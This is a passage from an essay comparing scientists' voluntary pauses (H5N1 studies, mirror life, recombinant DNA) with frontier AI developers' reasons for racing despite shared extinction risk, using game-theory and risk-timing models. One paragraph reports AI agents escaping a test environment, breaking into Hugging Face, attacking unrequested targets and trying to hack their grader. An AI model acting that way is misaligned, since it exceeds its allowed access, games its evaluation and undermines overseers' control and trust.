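According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), the signers assured the public that highly trained staff had done the experiments in secure laboratories, and wrote of a "perceived fear" that the virus might escape. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, and did not say that it was dangerous or that they feared for themselves. Fouchier, who helped initiate the letter, acknowledged that the signers were concerned governments might stop the research, and said, "It's a pity that it has come to this." The risk-communication expert Peter Sandman thought the aim was to reduce public debate.

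The pause lasted much longer than 60 days because the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended continuing it until authorities had settled the safety conditions. By July Fouchier wanted to resume. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both teams, told researchers to wait for a public discussion. Alabama Public Radio's *NIH Official Calls For Extension Of Moratorium On Bird Flu Experiments* (2012) also quotes Robert Webster, a prominent flu scientist who supported the pause. "At my dinner table, my grandchildren are concerned," he said, adding that he had to convince them the work was safe. This was a personal reason for restraint, though he was describing his family's fear rather than his own.

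Governments disagreed about what counted as safe. Dutch advisers accepted a strengthened version of biosafety level 3, while Canada required level 4. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. Forty researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, a year after it began, but only for countries that had dealt with the safety questions, as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, was not yet one of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

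Kawaoka used the shared danger as a reason to resume the research, arguing in WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) that the risk already existed in nature and that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger". If he was right, stopping made a pandemic more likely, so fear for his own life would have been a reason to continue. Fouchier said that everyone who had signed the 2012 letter now thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But the signers were judging the value of their own work, and MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reports that an editorial in *Nature* questioned whether the matter was settled.

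### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

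Synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass started working towards a mirror cell around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they recall hoping to study life with less contamination and to make drugs that the body would not break down. They changed their minds when they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be if they escaped.

In December 2024 they and 36 other scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants from ordinary bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections across many species, and doubted that any treatment or built-in safeguard would be enough. Most of them had been sceptical at first. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without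 compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. In 2025 two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life.

Scientists working on mirror life showed the strongest form of restraint by abandoning their goal altogether. They responded to an argument about a shared danger, at least a decade before anyone was likely to achieve the goal and before it had harmed anyone. Radiologists, by contrast, improved their protection only as colleagues died.

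It is less clear that they were afraid for themselves. Jack Szostak, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, told Zimmer (2024) that the consequences could be "globally disastrous". The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov said that an escape could be "devastating for the entire world", according to the American immunologists' association (AAI, 2025). Such a disaster could harm both men too, but neither mentioned his own death. When everyone shares a danger, selfish and unselfish people can give the same warning, so we can't tell from these statements which motive they had. Fear of regulation is easier to rule out, because the signers asked for new regulations and laws.

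Scientists and funders have responded faster than governments. In February 2025 researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar, and nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester have since held meetings or talks. The National Academies held a workshop on the science and how it might be governed, at the request of a fund set up to promote this discussion. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have said that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the work they support should avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror life to its guidance on research that could be misused. In February 2026 the WHO called for clear limits on self-replicating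 mirror organisms, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

Biologists who agree that mirror life should not be created must still decide which related research to allow. Mirror proteins may make useful drugs and cannot reproduce, but making longer and more complex mirror molecules would bring scientists closer to making a whole organism, and nobody has settled where research should stop. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. In November 2026, Glickstein and colleagues estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, but they still described the policy discussions as emerging.

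### What stopping cost

Mertz and Berg probably gave up the most. By June 1972, nine months before Cohen and Boyer succeeded, Mertz had hybrid molecules that *E. coli* might have copied, so she could have been the first to clone a gene. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the technique, naming only Cohen and Boyer as inventors, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to exploit it. Berg was upset to learn that his student Morrow had helped Cohen and Boyer overtake him.

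Having little to lose therefore cannot fully explain why Mertz and Berg stopped, although they could not have foreseen how much they would give up. Stanford's licensing manager thought most scientists did not grasp the technique's commercial importance until May 1974. Mertz and Berg's decision also did little to prevent the wider danger, because others soon developed the technique.

The 1974 moratorium was easier to accept because it applied to everyone, so nobody who obeyed it fell behind a rival. It also allowed many experiments, including work like Morrow's on frog DNA, though the letter urged caution with animal genes. The wait for the NIH rules delayed the riskiest experiments by about two years. The National Library of Medicine concedes that this briefly slowed progress, but argues that common rules later helped the research proceed safely.

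Researchers showed less restraint when they raced to be first. In early 1977 several teams were competing to clone the gene for insulin. Researchers at UCSF used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. They discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for several weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". These young scientists handled recombinant bacteria every day, so their own exposure should have made them careful. Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and its bacteria were producing insulin by September 1978.

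Flu researchers gave up a year of work they considered important for preparing for a pandemic. No bird flu pandemic occurred in that time, so the delay did no visible harm. Fouchier and Kawaoka still published their disputed papers during the pause, and their main rivals had stopped too. Scientists with American grants could hardly have continued, because the NIH had announced that it would observe the pause.

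Of the three groups of biologists, those who stopped work on mirror life have so far given up the least. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for it in 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total. Adamala and Glass say that very few laboratories were interested and that other methods could probably provide the same benefits. The 38 scientists asked for no new limits on research into mirror molecules as drugs, so they were giving up a distant goal while keeping most of the useful work. The gain from going ahead (B in the earlier inequality) was so small that even a slight chance of catastrophe was reason enough to stop.

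The temptation to create mirror life could grow as the technology improves, especially if one country suspected another of pursuing it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke a race.

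## Why a developer who expects to share the catastrophe may still go ahead

The biologists who abandoned mirror life lost little, and no rival was close to creating it. Frontier AI developers have much more to gain and several close rivals. A developer can believe in the danger, want very much to live, and still conclude that going ahead is the better choice. They may think that stopping would hardly make them safer, that losing the race would be almost as bad as dying, or that they will die anyway unless AI cures ageing.

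### How much safety one developer can buy by stopping

In the earlier inequality, B > (p − q) × L, q is the chance of catastrophe if the developer stops. If other firms keep building, q is not zero, so stopping lowers the chance of catastrophe by only p − q, which may be tiny even if p is large.

Suppose four firms are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and only the first one matters. One firm believes that its own system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and that any rival's would have a 20% chance. Then

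p = ¼ × 10% + ¾ × 20% = 17.5%

r = 20%

If this firm stopped, the chance that everyone dies, including its own staff, would rise by 2.5 percentage points, so fear of death is now a reason to keep building. Truman reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb.

The best reply is that these numbers are guesses that favor the firm. Each of the four firms can believe it is twice as careful as the others, but they cannot all be right. If they are equally careful, p − r is zero, and fear of the catastrophe gives a firm no reason either to stop or to go on. The calculation also assumes that the rivals carry on as before when the firm stops. If they felt less pressure and took enough care to cut their risk from 20% to 15%, stopping would lower the danger by 2.5 percentage points instead of raising it.

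One firm's restraint reduces the risk more if every firm's system adds its own danger, whoever finishes first. Gan (2026) models this case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats the best experts in every field. Each spends half its computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%, a figure Gan takes from another group's scenario and treats as an illustration. If one lab nearly stops, the other two cut their research to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. The reduction from one lab's restraint, p − r, is therefore 18 points. By Gan's formula, about 14 of these come from removing the lab's own contribution and about four from the rivals' slower pace. A common rule that best served all three labs would cut the risk to 6%.

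Eighteen points is a lot to someone who wants to live. The labs in the model race anyway, because each is maximizing the value of a company. Half of what a lab expects to own comes from its one-in-three chance of winning the market, and it loses nearly all of that half if it nearly stops. Ignoring the cost of delay, it can have a 25% chance of surviving with everything or a 43% chance of surviving with half:

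25% × 1 = 0.25, but 43% × ½ = 0.215

The company does better by racing. A founder or employee who cared mainly about staying alive would choose the 43%.

A developer may still doubt that restraint by a few firms matters when so many others are trying to build artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes with that goal in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any of them could succeed, the least cautious might decide the outcome for everyone. But a programme makes restraint by others less effective only if it could succeed soon, and the survey's count does not show how many could.

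### Why closer rivals take less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how a race can erode safety even when everyone shares the disaster. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives every team 0, so it affects them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is no better than disaster.

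Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It would then score almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which means s > Δ / e

The leader's safety can therefore be no higher than Δ / e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and if e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

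More rivals make the race closer. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the first and second teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At complete enmity, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Gan finds a similar pattern in a different model, where the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

In the formula, a greater fear of death means a lower e. A developer who thinks dying would be ten times as bad as losing has an e of 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is then enough for complete safety. This is close to what Rohin Shah expected when he argued that extinction is worse than losing. But it doesn't hold when the leading teams are exactly level. The lead, Δ, is then zero, and safety is also zero however small e is, because each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, and they undercut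 each other until neither takes any care.

Real developers can adjust their level of care over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while watching each other. Disaster ends both firms' profits, and it is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of progress in safety. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. When the danger is moderate, each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back, so neither can bring about mutual restraint alone, though both would prefer it.

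In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until a relentless rival catches up loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but this is enough to make it race. They assume that firms care only about profit, and point out that restraint would be easier if firms also counted wider losses. A founder who also feared for his life might well accept a loss of 1.5%.

The two models seem to give opposite results on secrecy. *Racing to the precipice* concludes that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The difference probably comes from how often the teams choose. When teams choose only once, a leader who learns that a rival is close cannot be very cautious without risking its lead. In a continuing contest, firms that can see each other's progress soon find out if one of them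 has stopped holding back.

### Whether going faster helps the racer

Katja Grace doubts that AI developers are in an arms race at all, in the sense that going faster would serve their own interests. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice. She then supposes that the players are building AI instead, and that there is a 50% chance that it destroys everything, which costs each of them ten units. One player's expected results are now:

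| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player should now do whatever the other does. On her figures, which she says are made up, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%.

These figures treat dying as no worse than losing to a rival. If the payoff for dying is −100 units instead of −10, a player whose rival is holding back should build only when the chance of destruction is below about 8%. If the rival is already building, the limit stays at 90%, because a second builder adds nothing to the danger in this game, so p − r is zero and the payoff for dying cancels out. Self-preservation can therefore prevent a race from starting without helping to end one already under way.

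Grace argues that someone already in a race has options besides speeding up. In another of her examples, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work. A player who puts everything into safety will certainly lose, but half the benefit of his work reaches the rival, which cuts the chance of doom to roughly 3.5%. If he raced instead, he would have only an even chance of winning, and his system would be unsafe. Slowing down is better for him on these numbers, but only if the rival uses his research, and some of Grace's friends doubted that the rival would.

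Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that AI development differs from an arms race mainly because the winner may be the AI itself. She returned to the point in April 2026 in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepting that developers are racing but denying that this shows racing is wise. She compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. This is a good answer to people who think catastrophe is likely and race anyway, but it has much less force against a developer who puts the danger at 2% and believes that coming second would be ruinous.

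### Building superintelligence to avoid dying

Grace listed the hope that AI will arrive in time to save the present generation from death among the less altruistic motives she had met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had helped devise the race model, made a calculation based on this hope in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks what would be best for people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

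Suppose that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

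The threshold also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 only about 33, so the threshold falls to 44%. Bostrom then supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which raises the threshold again. Finally, he allows for an extra decade mattering less to someone who already expects to live for centuries, which lowers it.

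All these thresholds compare launching now with never launching. A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by a tenth every year. The first year of waiting takes five points off the risk, while an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, so waiting is well worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes fewer points. If m is the yearly chance of dying and s the rate at which research reduces the risk, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to roughly

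m / (m + s) = 2.5 / (2.5 + 10) = 20%

Bostrom's full formulas give the following results, where each row adds an assumption to the one above.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth a year | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9 years | 19% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 44% | 11 years | 15% |
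| Life afterwards is twice as good | 72% | 7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8 years | 21% |

Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay. On the assumptions in the first row, if research cut the 50% risk by only 1% a year, launching at once would be best because waiting would reduce the risk too little. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be just under four years, because most of the work would soon be done. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come when researchers can study a finished system. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

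The hope of a very long life justifies an enormous risk only if the alternative is to give up superintelligence for good. If waiting is possible and research is making reasonable progress, even a selfish person should wait for years when the risk is high. The hope of a long life therefore gives a developer a motive to build superintelligence, but much less of a motive to race.

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in 2024, where the main benefit is wealth. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. Suppose that growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption, while the added risk is equivalent to losing 6% (1% × 6), so the planner keeps the AI running.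 As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and the planner stops when they value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If it is worth a quarter as much, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. According to Bostrom, the tolerable risk is much higher if the AI also saves lives. The planner is then risking years of life to gain more of them, and years of life do not lose their value as people get richer.

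### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström attacks Bostrom for counting only people already alive, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number who might live later. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions after publishing the case for them. The surgery comparison does read like advice. But the paper is no less accurate as a description of self-interest for leaving out future generations, because a selfish developer would leave them out too.

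Häggström's doubts about what people want are more damaging. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom's allowance for the diminishing value of extra years does seem too small. With the figure Bostrom uses in his main example, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double his remaining years. Probably few people would. If developers are as cautious as Häggström thinks most people are, the prospect of a very long life will not persuade them to accept a large risk.

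Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This argument concerns a developer's right to go ahead, not their willingness to do so.

Bostrom's own paper contains another reply. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people were confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without it. A developer who mainly wanted to live longer would therefore have good reason to pay for research on ageing first.

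### Who has a selfish reason to go ahead

Bostrom recognizes that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young, comfortable people. In his simplest formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth a year, someone with nine years to live should launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should wait about 13 years. Even this overstates the urgency for a young developer, because the formula assumes a constant yearly risk of death. A healthy 40-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next year, so he loses little by waiting.

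Money is a weak motive for people who already have plenty. In the version of Jones's model in which the planner runs the AI for 40 years, someone who consumes a hundred times the average values a year of life at more than ten years of consumption, so he would not run the AI even briefly just to get richer. But a wealthy founder may still want to win. Grace wrote in TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune.

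Fear of a catastrophe gives people a reason to race only if they think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as death, or much more likely than their own to cause it. Hostile governments can believe this more easily than two companies in the same city can. The companies can justify racing by pointing to a foreign rival, but that does not explain why they need to beat each other.

The counterfactual argument is strongest for people whose departure would change almost nothing, such as a single engineer. It removes their reason to stop, though it doesn't give them a reason to build. The argument is weaker for the leading firm, which can pause for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind, and whose pause might persuade others to slow down. Bostrom thinks such a pause would be relatively attractive, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

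## What frontier AI developers have said and done about a risk they share

Leaders of the main AI companies have openly discussed the chance that their work will end in catastrophe, and in 2026 several called for the whole industry to slow down. Unlike many early radiologists and dial painters, they know about the danger, but they have given up very little so far.

### How likely they think a catastrophe is

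*Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes estimates by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and by the former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. It also quotes a range of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) dates that range to 2023. Amodei's other two figures appeared in Fortune (2023) and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave his estimate in September 2026, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

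| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Former OpenAI team head | 10–90% | A catastrophe as serious as extinction |
| Amodei, July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" |
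| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years |

Amodei's wording is less precise than Legg's or Hubinger's. Many people could survive a disaster for civilization, so he may put the chance of his own death lower than these figures suggest. His estimates hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, although AI improved greatly. Perhaps he thought safety research had kept pace, or was repeating a rough impression. Even 10% is a large risk to accept knowingly. A German who took up X-ray work in 1896 ran a similar risk of dying from it, but didn't know about the danger.

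Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI. Häggström concludes that ignorance of the risk cannot explain why they keep developing AI.

### The reasons they give for continuing

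Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real. He stopped delaying when he decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the outcome would most likely be good, but he had partly accepted that it might not be, and said he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

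Amodei's reasons are more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that this urgency is personal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Amodei presents his own cancer as a reason to build AI. When he argues for slowing down, he says that developers "owe it to humanity to try".

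He also argues that holding back would leave AI to authoritarian governments. *Two Anthropics* describes a similar belief behind Anthropic's founding in 2021, that powerful AI was coming anyway and so developers who cared about safety had to be among the leaders. They would then draw rivals into a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how this works in recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

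Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, improving them does not justify the acceleration. The industry's history lends this objection some support. By Häggström's account, distrust of DeepMind helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then helped to inspire both Anthropic and Musk's company xAI. Each group of founders wanted to make the outcome safer but also added a competitor.

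A few prominent people do not share the wish for human survival that the self-preservation argument depends on. *Making Sense of the Death Race* recounts that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, fell out with Musk after accusing him of favouring humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and took our place. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers more commonly regard human extinction as bad but shrug off the danger.

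### Offers to slow down if others do

Anthropic wrote in early June 2026 that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily pause AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. ThePrint's *AI is now building itself, getting out of Human control* (2026) reported that Amodei said all the relevant developers would have to agree, whether or not they got along.

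In a late July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the prevailing view was that no company could risk slowing down alone.

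On 12 September Amodei went further and said that developers must slow down now. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take one on its own, giving outside evaluators employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two were common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk quickly agreed that development should slow, and that Altman promised evaluators similar access. Trent adds that Hassabis agreed too.

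If each of these men would prefer to slow down together, they are in the kind of race that Grace and Fudenberg and Koh described, in which an agreement would serve everyone. But a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires no sacrifice until everyone else slows down. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support. The government offered something much weaker at the end of September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

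Amodei's position on pausing has shifted. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Yet in November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

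### What the companies did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the company released a version to the public with restrictions on its hacking abilities. The delay and the restrictions cost Anthropic some sales. But its stated fear was that criminals would use the model against other people's computers, and it did not suggest that Mythos might kill its developers.

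In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a confined test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Rohin Shah had hoped that survivable failures like this would teach developers to be careful, and to some extent this one did. Amodei gave the incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

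OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. The stated reason was again a danger well short of extinction. The delay cannot have lasted long, since Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, was already ranking a version of Astra in November.

Anthropic's latest measure more directly addresses the risk of losing control of AI. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the wait could lengthen over time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model.

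Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström replies that it is far too small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and critically powerful AI. Six waits would add up to 12 weeks, but Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The real delay would be even shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

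### Who is exposed, who decides and who gains

Extinction would kill everyone, but the power to slow down and the rewards for going ahead are much less evenly spread.

Engineers can earn six- or seven-figure salaries, but an individual engineer can do little about the pace of AI development except leave. By June 2025, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the industry after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

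Coxon is the clearest recent example of a developer who gave up the work and cited a shared danger as his reason. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what people in the industry believe, but he did not resign. Extinction would kill both men, so their exposure cannot explain why only one resigned. Hubinger works on alignment and may think he reduces the danger by staying, whereas Coxon's job was to make models more capable.

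Coxon was speaking for his colleagues as well as himself, but a proper staff survey would be better evidence of what they believe. The July statement is a poor substitute because it does not show how many people declined to sign or how likely the signers think a catastrophe is. People could also sign it without giving up their shares or their hopes of promotion.

Executives have far more control, as Amodei showed when he imposed the 14-day wait. They are exposed to the risk, know about it and are in charge, a combination that no one at US Radium had. They also have the most to gain. According to *Two Anthropics*, the company's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's public share sale to 19 November 2026, 11 days before Amodei announced the wait.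 In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but doubts that the head of the company winning the race should help set the pace. Amodei had acknowledged part of the problem in January by listing AI companies among the dangers because of the power they hold, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Investors can influence executives, but the risk of extinction gives them no financial reason to do so. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so they can ignore the risk when choosing between shares in an AI company and shares in a railway. They might still object because they want to live. Musk also has an indirect interest in a rival's success, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

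Businesses that deploy AI get a useful product, and if one of them cancelled its contract, it would have little effect on the pace of development. They have more influence as a group. Amodei says that AI developers sometimes adopt a safety practice because customers have chosen a competitor that already follows it.

Most people have the least control, and Häggström compares them to passengers in a taxi. The driver sees a bridge starting to lift and proposes jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would block almost any large project. He wants well-informed voters to decide in elections where AI is a central issue, and cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow the race to superintelligence.

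### Why they go on

Yudkowsky and Soares think habit explains more of this behaviour than money and reasoning about an AI race do, though they accept that an engineer who believes leaving would change nothing may stay for the salary. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure of 10% is 10,000 times as high, and he gave it while assuring viewers that everything would probably be fine. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a guess can be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic, and that being unable to do better than guess is itself alarming.

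They compare AI researchers with anaesthetists, who for more than two decades from the 1950s lost between one and ten patients in every 10,000. The rate then fell about a hundredfold after the profession adopted simple monitoring standards. Anaesthetists had apparently grown used to a death rate that was low compared with surgery's. This shows that skilled people can tolerate a risk they could easily reduce. But the patients bore that risk, so it doesn't show that people grow equally used to danger to themselves. The criticality experiments at Los Alamos are better evidence of that.

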